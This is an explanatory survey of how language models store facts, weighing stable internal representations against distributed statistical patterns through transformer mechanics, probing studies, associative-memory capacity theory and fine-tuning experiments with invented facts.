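# How language models store facts: stable representations or fragile statistical patterns

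## The two readings and what separates them

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that text well. Nobody enters facts directly. Yet a trained model will continue "Marie Curie discovered" with "radium" without looking anything up, so something in the weights must make "radium" likelier there than "penicillin". Researchers and philosophers disagree about what that something is. On one view, the weights hold a stable internal representation of the fact, which the model uses wherever the fact is relevant. On the other, many weights fitted to patterns of words happen to produce the right answer together, without any stable representation of the fact,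 and a small disturbance can upset that result.

The idea that a language model contains facts owes much to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019). A knowledge base is a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, discovered, radium), and users query it by leaving a part blank, as in (Dante, born-in, X). To test whether a language model could answer such queries directly from its weights, the paper introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which turned triples into sentences with a gap for the model to fill. BERT-large, a model from 2018, recalled facts about as accurately as a knowledge base that standard software had extracted from texts known to contain them.

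That result made it natural to describe facts as entries inside the model, but the test supports a weaker claim. *BEAR* (2024), a later benchmark, was designed to address two of LAMA's limits. LAMA allows only answers that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it suits only models trained to fill gaps, not those that write text from left to right. One correct completion of one sentence also cannot show whether a model would give the same answer to every query for that fact, as a database would.

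### One fact on its way through a transformer

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the version used in GPT, Gemini and Claude by following a single token through it. The same method works for the Curie example.

The model first splits the prompt "Marie Curie discovered" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token. The model gives each token an initial list of numbers, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. At this stage, nothing in the list for "Curie" reflects that "Marie" came before it.

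The list then passes through a stack of transformer blocks, each of which adds something to it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each block has two parts, and the first, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention head (a block runs several in parallel) computes a query vector q from the current token's hidden state, along with a key vector k and a value vector v for each token it can draw on. It compares q with each k to get a similarity score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares a₁, a₂, … that sum to one. The head then adds a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … to the current token's hidden state. This way, the hidden state for "Curie" can take in information from "Marie" and come to represent the physicist rather than her husband Pierre or the curie, the unit of radioactivity.

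The other part of the block is the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's hidden state on its own. Leaving out some detail, it replaces the hidden state h with

h + W₂ σ(W₁h)

where the weight matrix W₁ expands the list, the function σ suppresses weak values, and W₂ brings the list back to its original length. Beckmann and Queloz describe an idealised case in which one number in the expanded list is high exactly when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. A single large weight in W₂, leading from that number to another that stands for "in San Francisco", would then be the stored fact. In the Curie case, one weight would lead from "Marie Curie" to "discovered radium".

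Real models seldom look like this. They usually represent Curie as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many numbers in the list, and they use the same numbers in the mixtures for other things. W₂ then uses all its weights at once to convert the Curie direction into a sum of other directions, one for each associated fact. Researchers often describe the MLP layer as an associative memory because it returns a stored value in response to a matching key.

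After the last block, the model makes its prediction from the hidden state of the final token alone. That token is "discovered", so anything the model has recalled about Curie at an earlier position must reach this one by way of attention. The model converts the final state into a raw score z, called a logit, for every item in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(radium) = exp(z_radium) / Σ exp(z_j)

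with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that "radium" comes out at 0.6 and "polonium" at 0.2. Both continuations are true, since Curie discovered both elements. The figures do not reveal whether the model holds two facts about her or has two words that tend to follow her name.

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, but its hidden states exist only while it processes one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, call what training leaves in the weights parametric memory, and what builds up while a model reads a prompt contextual memory. An invented fact in a prompt will appear in the hidden states but not in the weights. Many tools for studying models' internals read hidden states. They can show that information about radium is present while the model processes a sentence about Curie, but finding out which weights put it there requires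 a further step, usually changing the weights and seeing what happens.

### Two families of view

On the stable-representation reading, a model has an internal state that stands for a fact. This state persists when the fact is reworded or the weights change slightly, and it serves many different tasks. On the statistical-coordination reading, a fact is the joint effect of many weights fitted to word patterns, and nothing separable stands for it. Both names are labels for families of views rather than established terms, and few authors would accept everything in either family.

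Beckmann and Queloz are fairly near the stable-representation reading. They argue that when a model outputs "Marie Curie was a physicist", the sentence can express an internal link between a feature for Curie and a feature for physicists, rather than just being a likely string of words. They draw part of their evidence from 2024 work by Templeton and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. That team found a direction in the hidden states that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across descriptions, languages and images. When they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. This is good evidence that the model has a state representing the bridge, but weaker evidence about facts, because representing the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco also requires a link between the bridge and the city. Beckmann and Queloz regard whatever understanding models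 have as radically different from human understanding.

The best-known view on the other side is that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that this description can be read in two ways. It may describe only the task of combining tokens according to how they occur in text, which nobody need dispute. It may also be a claim about the method, that the model draws at random from a huge learned table of word combinations. Only the claim about method conflicts with the idea of internal representations. Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar view, which they call deflationary, that a language model does at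 enormous scale what older programs did by counting how often "The best pet is a" continues with "dog" and how often with "cat".

The statistical-coordination reading claims less than either of these, so refuting the parrot view does not refute it. A model could do much more than count, and could even have clean internal states for Curie and for radium, while the connection between the two was still spread across thousands of weights that also do other work.

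The word "coordination" has a separate use in this literature. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, uses it for a proposed control layer above the model that selects among the model's learned patterns, checks its reasoning and tracks its commitments. This use has no bearing on how weights jointly hold a fact.

### Four questions in one

People who argue over whether models "really" store facts are often arguing about different things. The debate covers at least four questions about a stored fact: its format, location, accessibility and durability.

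Format concerns what the weights connect. They might record only that "Curie" and "radium" often appear near each other in text, or they might record a relation with roles, in which Curie is the discoverer and radium the thing discovered. If they recorded only nearness, any mention of Curie should make "radium" more likely, even after "Marie Curie was born in". Location concerns how many weights store the fact, whether a few in one layer or many across the network. Access concerns whether the model produces the fact consistently when asked "Who discovered radium?", when completing "Marie Curie discovered", when prompted in French, and when the fact is one step in a longer problem. Durability concerns whether the model keeps the fact when further training or an edit to a different fact changes the weights.

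Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Most people remember the alphabet all their lives but hesitate when asked which letter comes before Q, because they can easily recall it only in forward order. In a database on a single disk, any query can retrieve an entry, but one bad sector can destroy it. So a finding that many weights contribute to the Curie fact shows where the fact is stored, but not how easily it can be damaged or how many kinds of prompt can retrieve it.

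Spreading a fact across many weights can make it less fragile, provided that disturbances to those weights are independent of one another. Suppose a hundred weights contribute equally to the score for "radium", and a disturbance changes each one at random by about 10 per cent. The changes partly cancel, so the score moves by only about 1 per cent (10 divided by the square root of 100). If a single weight stored the whole fact, the same disturbance would move the score by about 10 per cent, and deleting that weight would remove the fact. But if a round of training changes all hundred weights by 10 per cent in the same direction, the changes don't cancel, and the score moves by the full 10 per cent.

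Yetman calls this sort of redundancy ubiquitous in both biological and artificial networks, and some training methods are designed to encourage it. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Redundancy also complicates experiments. If two parts of a model can each produce "radium" alone, disabling either leaves the answer unchanged, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the disabled part had no role.

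The more serious threat to a spread-out fact is overlap with other facts. Beckmann and Queloz describe superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The result is interference, meaning that text that activates one feature also slightly activates any other whose direction overlaps with it. If two facts overlap in this way, altering one may disturb the other. How badly depends on how much they overlap, which we can't determine by arguing about words like "distributed".

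Learning from statistics also doesn't rule out having representations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) responds to the objection that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences. It argues that this objection infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped. Similarly, a model might come to represent who discovered what because this improves its predictions about text.

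Beckmann and Queloz add a case, called grokking, in which this seems to happen during training. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later, its performance on new examples can improve sharply while measures of its internal complexity fall, as if it had replaced the memorised cases with a rule. Pure word counting gives no reason to expect that. But grokking only partly helps explain how a model stores a fact like "Marie Curie discovered radium". A network can replace memorised sums with a method for adding, but the Curie fact doesn't follow from a rule, so the model has to memorise it in some form. The two readings disagree about what that form is.

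### What would count as a representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that a model's internal state should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. The conditions apply to a state that marks a sentence as true or false and to the method used to read it, such as a probe. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to predict something from the model's hidden state alone, in this case whether the sentence is true.

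Accuracy requires the read-out to be largely correct on questions where there is good reason to expect the model to be right. This matters because there is little point in attributing beliefs to a model if true beliefs do not help explain its success. But accuracy alone is a poor guide. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements very well on data without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, where guessing gives 50. The probes had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

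Coherence requires a model to treat logically related sentences consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and their negations as false. The same read-out should work on compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". An experimenter can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true, but many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, are about as coherent as truth.

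The uniformity condition requires that a single way of reading out truth work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. It fails if the direction for "true" flips when the topic changes. The use condition requires that the hidden state guide what the model outputs. Without it, a probe might pick up information in the hidden state that plays no part in the answer.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tests all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting their hidden states along the directions found by the probes reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that generalised across domains. Coherence, the condition closest to the question of access, was only moderate, so the weaker result concerns the point on which the two readings differ most.

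Even if a model fully met all four conditions, much of the dispute would remain open. The conditions concern a general marker of truth in the hidden states, and a model could have an excellent marker of this kind while its answer "radium" still came from scattered weights that also have many other functions. None of the conditions involves changing the weights, so they don't test durability either.

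Yetman sets conditions for representation, which is more basic than belief. In his account, a state R in a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Information here means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H measures uncertainty. It is above zero whenever learning R or z reduces uncertainty about the other. Behaviour is robust if it persists when circumstances change slightly.

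He wants to rule out the rival explanation that the model uses a look-up table. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, and a model that worked from a table of memorised inputs should likewise fail on inputs outside it. His main counterexample is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a view of the board. When they withheld a quarter of the game tree from training, the model still produced legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time. His other case comes from Patel and Pavlick, who gave a language model sixty pairings of colour codes with colour names and then tested it on a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. The figure was 36 per cent when they rotated all the pairings,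 which preserved the relations among colours but made each pairing unlikely to match anything in the training text.

Yetman puts more weight on an intervention by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg than on behaviour alone, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. A driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have used a map or tried every road. In the intervention, the researchers located the state of each Othello square in the model's hidden states and flipped a square from "yours" to "mine". The model's predicted moves then fitted the altered board. Yetman concludes from evidence like this that representations drive the behaviour of language models in some cases, though he accepts that look-up drives it in others.

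It is unclear how far this carries over to stored facts. The position on an Othello board follows from the moves, so a model can work it out for games it has never seen. But nothing in the prompt "Marie Curie discovered" allows a model to work out "radium", so it has to look the answer up somehow. Yetman's argument removes the objection that transformers cannot, in principle, form states that stand for things and use them as such, but it does not establish that each fact has such a state. For facts, the nearest equivalent to the missing quarter of the game tree would be a question worded in a way that the training text never used.

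He also differs from Herrmann and Levinstein over truth. Someone who holds a map upside down will consistently go the wrong way but still has a map. By the same reasoning, a model that answered "uranium" to every version of the Curie question would have a stable representation of a falsehood. Experiments on storage must therefore measure consistency separately from correctness.

A sceptic can accept all of Yetman's experiments without accepting his conclusion. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) offers a basis for doing so by distinguishing "statistical encoding" from "content-manipulable representation". Weights and hidden states are statistical encodings because they compress regularities in data, and Wu allows that some theories call this representation. To be a content-manipulable representation, a state must also be directed at a target, and the system's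 operations must depend on what the state is about, not merely on where it falls in a statistical space. The state must also be capable of being wrong in a way that counts as failure within the system itself, regardless of how an outside observer judges it. An encoding that lacks these properties remains an encoding, however complex it becomes.

This reply has some force against the Othello intervention. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a square, they changed what the state was about and where it fell in the statistical space at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Yetman's four conditions also don't require that an error count as an error for the system. But he expressly leaves open whether models have beliefs or knowledge, so the reply applies mainly to a stronger claim than his. The disagreement may not matter much in practice for stored facts. Whether "radium" survives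 a rewording or an edit depends on how the weights are arranged, and an encoding without Wu's three marks could still be stable in every respect that an experimenter can measure.

### What each reading leads one to expect

If the stable-representation reading is right, a model that answers the Curie question correctly in one wording should answer it correctly in nearly all others, and when it is wrong, it should make the same mistake each time. An edit to the weights that replaces radium with another element should carry over to new wordings and to other questions whose answers depend on the fact. Storing or altering an unrelated fact should not change this one.

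If the statistical-coordination reading is right, the model's answer should vary with the wording of the prompt, especially when that wording is unlike the training text. An edit should work for the edited sentence and very similar ones, have less effect on less similar sentences, and cause side effects wherever the model uses the same weights for something else. Recall of the Curie fact should get worse as changes to other facts accumulate, and fastest when those facts overlap most with it.

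## Theory: how one weight matrix can hold many facts

Mathematicians can calculate exactly how much overlapping facts interfere with one another in a single weight matrix. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace the model used for this to a "correlation matrix memory" that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972, decades before the transformer. The model is now a common simplified picture of how a transformer's weights turn "Marie Curie discovered" into "radium".

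### Storing facts by adding them up

Suppose each fact pairs a key with a value, both of them lists of d numbers. The key k stands for the prompt, say the hidden state after "Marie Curie discovered", and the value v stands for "radium". (Unlike the keys and values in attention, these pairs are fixed.) To store one fact, multiply every number in v by every number in k. This gives a d × d table called the outer product, written v kᵀ. To store N facts, add up their N tables:

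W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

To recall fact j, multiply W by its key. Each table in the sum then returns its own value, scaled by the overlap between its key and k_j, where overlap means the dot product k_i · k_j. If every key has length 1, k_j overlaps with itself by exactly 1, and the result is

W k_j = v_j + Σ (k_i · k_j) v_i

with the sum running over all the other facts. The first part is the answer. The rest is crosstalk, a little of every other stored value, in proportion to how far its key overlaps with the one in use.

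Keys at right angles to one another would produce no crosstalk, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would therefore use a million weights to store 1,000 facts. Storing more requires letting the keys overlap, which is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks, while warning that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Features share a hidden state in those networks, whereas whole facts share a weight matrix in Kohonen's memory, but the interference has the same form. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes little interference between features when a toy network compresses them mildly, and a lot when it compresses them hard.

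### A worked example

Suppose d = 1,000 and all keys and values are random vectors of length 1. In so many dimensions, two random vectors are nearly at right angles, and their dot product typically has a size of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. We read out an answer by comparing W k_j with every stored value and picking the one with the highest dot product, much as a language model picks the token with the highest logit.

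The right answer scores 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about √N/d. A wrong answer scores 0 on average. Its score varies because its value may by chance resemble the right value, its key may by chance resemble the key in use, and all the other facts add crosstalk. The two chance resemblances each have variance 1/d and the crosstalk has variance of about N/d², so the standard deviation is √(2/d + N/d²). Recall works if the right answer scores higher than all N − 1 wrong answers.

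| Facts stored | Standard deviation of a wrong answer's score | Typical best wrong answer | How often the right answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.4 | almost always |
| 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.9 | about three times in four |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.4 | about one time in ten |

Even in the top row, the matrix's output does not resemble the correct value. With 10,000 facts, the crosstalk in W k_j is about three times as long as the correct value. Recall succeeds because the crosstalk points in no particular direction, so only about a thirtieth of its length falls along any one candidate. Recall therefore depends heavily on choosing from a fixed list. The Hopfield network, a well-known memory model from 1982, has to reproduce the stored pattern itself, and *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) gives its limit as about 0.14d patterns,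 which would be 140 here.

Even where recall fails, in the bottom row, a formula from Barnfield and colleagues implies that the right answer usually still ranks in the top hundred or so when there are 100,000 facts. That doesn't help if the model must answer at once, but it might be enough if later layers can narrow the list.

### Why capacity follows the number of weights

The highest of N random scores lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. When N is large, one standard deviation is about √N/d. The best wrong answer therefore catches up with the right one, at a score of 1, when √(2 ln N) × √N/d = 1, or

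d² = 2N ln N

The left side is the number of weights. Because ln N grows slowly, the number of facts that fit is nearly proportional to the number of weights. Doubling d quadruples the weights and, at this size, makes room for about 3.6 times as many facts.

Barnfield and colleagues proved that this rough estimate gives the true limit for large matrices with random keys and values. If d² exceeds 2N ln N by any fixed proportion, some matrix almost certainly recalls all N facts, and if d² falls short by any fixed proportion, almost certainly no matrix does, regardless of training. For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,000 facts. Real matrices of this size do somewhat better, and the researchers conjecture a correction that fits their simulations and would raise the figure to about 67,000.

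Kohonen's plain sum falls well short of this. It needs d² above 8N ln N to recall every fact, which allows about 13,000 facts. It can recall a typical fact at much higher loads, but the right answer's score varies too, and among thousands of facts it will be too low for a few. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the true limit can be reached by setting aside a small block of dimensions to correct just those few.

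Trained matrices reach this limit differently from the plain sum. Giorlandino and colleagues found the same limit using methods from statistical physics, then compared the scores inside trained matrices with those from the plain sum. In the plain sum, right answers score well on average but vary widely. In a trained matrix near its limit, the wrong answers' scores are unchanged, and each right answer scores just above the highest of them. Accuracy in their simulations stayed perfect up to a certain load and then fell sharply. A nearly full matrix can therefore recall every fact correctly by only a narrow margin, so accuracy tests alone would not show that it is close to failing.

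The plain sum also shows that a fact can be both distributed and separable. Each of the million weights contains a contribution from all 10,000 facts, so no weight stores only the fact about Marie Curie. But her fact has its own term in the sum, and anyone who knows its key and value can remove the fact by subtracting that term. Some methods for editing facts in real models start from this idea. Nobody could find the term from the weights alone, because infinitely many other sets of tables add up to the same million numbers.

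Such a memory tolerates random damage well. With 10,000 facts stored, deleting a random tenth of the weights lowers the right answer's score from 1 to about 0.9 and leaves the best wrong answer's score near 0.4, so recall hardly drops. Storing another 90,000 facts in the intact matrix harms recall far more.

### From one matrix to a transformer

To recall a fact from a real prompt, the model first has to pick out the subject and the relation from the surrounding words and combine them into a key. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) studied a task that includes this step. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens, and the model must output the matching answer.

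With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer can answer every prompt correctly if the number of weights in its MLP layer is proportional to S × R, apart from logarithmic factors, and its attention heads are wide enough to pick out S + R different tokens. Another version of the theorem uses no MLP and stores the facts in the attention weights. No method could use far fewer weights, because the weights have to store enough bits to specify every answer. If each of N answers is equally likely to be any of M options, specifying them takes N log₂ M bits.

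The two versions store facts in different formats. In the MLP version, attention finds the two tokens and adds their vectors, and the MLP maps each sum, such as "Curie" plus "discovered", to an answer, so every pairing of subject and relation has its own term. The attention-only version has no term for the pairing and instead adds two blends of answers. The blend for "Curie" contains every answer connected with her, such as radium, Warsaw and 1867, and the blend for "discovered" contains everything that anyone in the data discovered, such as radium, penicillin and Neptune. Radium scores highest because it is the only answer in both blends. This relies on the paper's assumption that no answer belongs to two relations.

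Both versions answer every prompt in the task correctly. The MLP version looks like the stable-representation reading, with a state for the whole triple. The attention-only version is close to the statistical-coordination reading, since it outputs "radium" only because of the combined effect of two looser associations. We therefore can't tell from perfect recall which format a model uses. When the researchers trained small transformers on the task, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of parameters (weights), and models could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention weights.

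Nichani and colleagues also followed a simplified attention model through training. It learned to use the relation before the subject, so for a while its predictions depended only on the relation. At that stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name the capital of a random country. They call this a form of hallucination.

A capacity that is optimal "apart from logarithmic factors" can still be far below the optimum. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) calculates that the guaranteed capacity of the 2024 MLP construction is lower than the optimum by a factor of up to (log F)^11, where F is the number of facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reaches the optimum for random directions with an explicit recipe for the weights. The recipe also works inside transformers, and the paper demonstrates changing a transformer's facts by swapping one MLP for another.

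### Measured capacity in bits

Some facts contain more information than others. A date of birth has thousands of possible values, while the name of a continent has only a handful. Researchers therefore usually measure capacity in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. By this measure, the best single matrix in the theory above holds about 0.7 bits per weight, because each of its N facts specifies one of N values and so contains log₂ N bits.

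Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the figure for whole transformers. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a date and city of birth, university, major, employer and workplace, and trained models from scratch only on these biographies. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, hold about 47.6 bits of information. They used only the probabilities that a model gave to the names and attribute values to calculate the minimum number of bits its weights must contain.

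Models that were trained on each fact 1,000 times peaked at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

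Rounding each trained weight from 16 bits to 8 left capacity unchanged, but rounding to 4 cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The 8-bit result is direct evidence that facts can survive small disturbances to every weight at once, at least when the disturbances are not all in the same direction. Removing the MLP layers also left capacity unchanged after 1,000 exposures, which fits the theorem that attention weights can store facts too. After 100 exposures, removing them cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

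Other text competes for the same weights. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages limited the drop to a factor of 2.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the other well-known figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits to specify and each string takes 704. If a model has memorised part of a string, a compression program can use the model's predictions to write the string in fewer bits. The researchers added up the bits saved over the whole dataset. As they enlarged the dataset, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights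 in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

They describe their estimate as slightly larger than Allen-Zhu and Li's, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) calls it a refinement and combines the two into a range of 2 to 4 bits. However, the two estimates measure different things. The biography models also had to learn how English sentences express a birthday or a job, and the estimate leaves out the capacity this used. Random strings contain only the material to memorise. The tasks also differ, because a biography model has to get from a name and an attribute to a value across many sentence templates, whereas a random-string model only has to continue a string from its beginning.

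The amount of repetition also differed. Each model in the random-string experiments trained on about two billion strings, counting repeats. A model that could store 35,000 strings could have trained on each one more than 50,000 times.

Later experiments suggest that the number of bits a model can store per parameter is not a universal constant. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and got about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied a similar count to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. It got 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and treats that figure as a lower bound. The robust result is that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

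These numbers measure how much a model stores, but not how easily it can use what it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored nearly 2 bits per parameter even when each person had only one biography in fixed wording, about the same as when the biographies varied. But they cite their own earlier work, in which models trained on single, fixed biographies could answer almost no questions about the facts.

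### Where real models depart from the theory

Real keys aren't random, and the hidden states for "Marie Curie discovered" and "Pierre Curie discovered" presumably have much in common. Suppose their keys overlap by 0.6 instead of the usual 0.03, and that the matrix stores piezoelectricity as Pierre's discovery. When the model recalls Marie's discovery, piezoelectricity then starts with a score of 0.6 instead of 0. With 10,000 facts in the plain sum, radium still scores higher nearly every time, but with 40,000, piezoelectricity scores higher about one time in twelve. When a matrix holds many facts, its wrong answers should therefore come mostly from facts with similar keys.

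Training can remove some of this overlap. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that if all the keys are stretched along the same directions, the best matrix can undo the stretch without reducing capacity. Training may also exploit regularities in the facts. *The Cost of Compression* (2026), which derives a lower limit on factual error for a memory of a given size, treats facts as a completely random mapping but acknowledges that real knowledge is full of redundancy. For example, someone who knows that Curie worked in Paris can guess the country. Training may also place related things near one another, which is known as geometric memory. The assumption of random keys rules this out.

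A second simplification is that the theory considers only one layer. Large models have dozens, so an early layer doesn't have to produce the final answer, and the right value could remain one strong candidate among many. But the rest of the network has to be able to use a layer's output, and *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* finds a trade-off between how much an MLP stores and how usable it is inside a transformer.

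The plain sum also gives every fact equal weight, although the training text repeats some facts millions of times and others rarely. According to Nichani and colleagues, a memory too small for all its facts can nearly reach the lowest possible error by storing the most frequent ones. If a common fact enters the sum with twice the weight, its right answer scores 2 instead of 1, but it also adds more crosstalk to every other fact, so one matrix can hold some facts much more reliably than others.

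The simplification that matters most to the dispute between the two readings is that each fact has a single wording. A new wording would produce a somewhat different key. If that key overlaps with the stored one by 0.4, the right answer scores only about 0.4, while the wrong answers score much as before. With 1,000 facts in the matrix, the best wrong answer scores below 0.2, so the new wording still retrieves the right answer. With 10,000 facts, the best wrong answer also scores about 0.4, so the new wording fails about half the time, even though the original wording almost always retrieves the right answer.

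So the same storage rule, in a matrix of the same size, fits the stable-representation reading when the matrix stores few facts and the statistical-coordination reading when it stores many. We can't tell from the theory which case applies to a given fact in a trained model, because that depends on how often the training text repeated the fact, what else is stored in the same weights and how far a new wording shifts the key.

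## Controlled training: what models learn from planted facts

Outsiders can rarely check how often a commercial model's training text links Marie Curie to radium, or in what words. This makes a correct answer hard to interpret, since a question that looks new to the experimenter may closely match a training sentence. To avoid this problem, researchers invent facts and train models on them. The researchers then know every training sentence that mentions each fact, and they can choose those sentences to suit the experiment. A model also can't infer an invented fact from anything else it has learned.

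### Stated and implied facts

Researchers can use planted facts to test directly whether a model's weights record a relation or only that two names occur together. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 pairs of linked facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lion. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, existing models on text about these facts. The models were Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma, with 7 billion.

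One version of the text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings, while the other only implied it. For example, a passage that implied the fact might give each of several cities a colour, including green for Copperton, and then say that the capital of Andoria was green. These colours applied only within that passage, and the other cities appeared alongside Andoria as often as Copperton did. The model therefore could not identify the capital by counting which words occurred together, and had to connect Copperton with Andoria through the colour.

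The researchers compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". In models trained on the stated facts, the two were almost equal, although these models gave Copperton a much higher probability than other cities. They had linked Copperton to "Andoria" and "capital", but "not" had little effect on their predictions. Models trained on the implied facts distinguished the two sentences. Zhang and colleagues connect the first result with an error in models trained on ordinary text, which sometimes name Toronto as the capital of Canada because it occurs with "Canada" so often.

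They also tested how well the models could use the facts. They asked reverse questions, such as which city is famous for its lion; indirect questions, such as which of two cities' famous animals runs faster; and two-fact questions, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

| Accuracy (per cent) | Llama 3 8B, stated | Llama 3 8B, implied | Gemma 7B, stated | Gemma 7B, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
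| Direct question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Reverse question | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Indirect question | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Two-fact question | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

Testing with direct questions alone would have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of training. A larger model did not make better use of stated facts. After training on stated facts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered every direct question correctly but scored only 42.5 per cent on multiple choice and 35.0 per cent on two-fact questions.

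Part of the gain from implied facts may come from practice with similar question formats rather than from a different kind of storage. A passage that lists several cities and picks one out by its colour resembles a multiple-choice question, and following the colour from one name to another resembles a two-fact question. Practice explains the negation result less well, since the passages contained no special training on "not". The advantage also appeared with real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that combine facts, the smaller Llama's accuracy was 61.3 per cent after training on ordinary statements and 74.6 per cent after training on implied ones, while its single-fact accuracy was about 98 per cent either way.

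To find out where the models had stored the new facts, Zhang and colleagues reset some layers to their weights from before fine-tuning and tested what the models could still do. After training on stated facts, direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After training on implied facts, both kinds of answer depended on the lowest third. They concluded that models store co-occurrence and true factual association in different layers.

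But the separation is not fixed. When only the lowest third of the smaller Llama's layers was trained on stated facts, the model still scored 100 per cent on direct questions but only 51.2 per cent on multiple choice, so the lower layers had learned co-occurrence too. The same layers can therefore hold a fact in a usable or unusable format, depending on the training text.

A further experiment suggests why models stop at co-occurrence. After training a model on stated facts, the researchers reset the upper two-thirds of its layers and trained the whole model again on the same sentences. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2 to 71.3 per cent and two-fact accuracy from 38.8 to 51.2. They argue that a model learns co-occurrence quickly and that this predicts the training sentences as well as possible, so no error remains to drive further learning. Resetting the layers brings the error back.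 The gains suggest that plain statements contain enough information for a model to learn more than co-occurrence, but that ordinary training does little to make it do so.

### One wording or many, one direction or both

Training on ten wordings of a fact was enough for Zhang's models to answer direct questions about it. A model trained on only one wording may fail even at this. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies they had seen in a single, fixed form, but could answer almost no questions about them. When each person had several biographies, with different wordings and sentence orders, the models could answer questions about people not covered by their practice questions.

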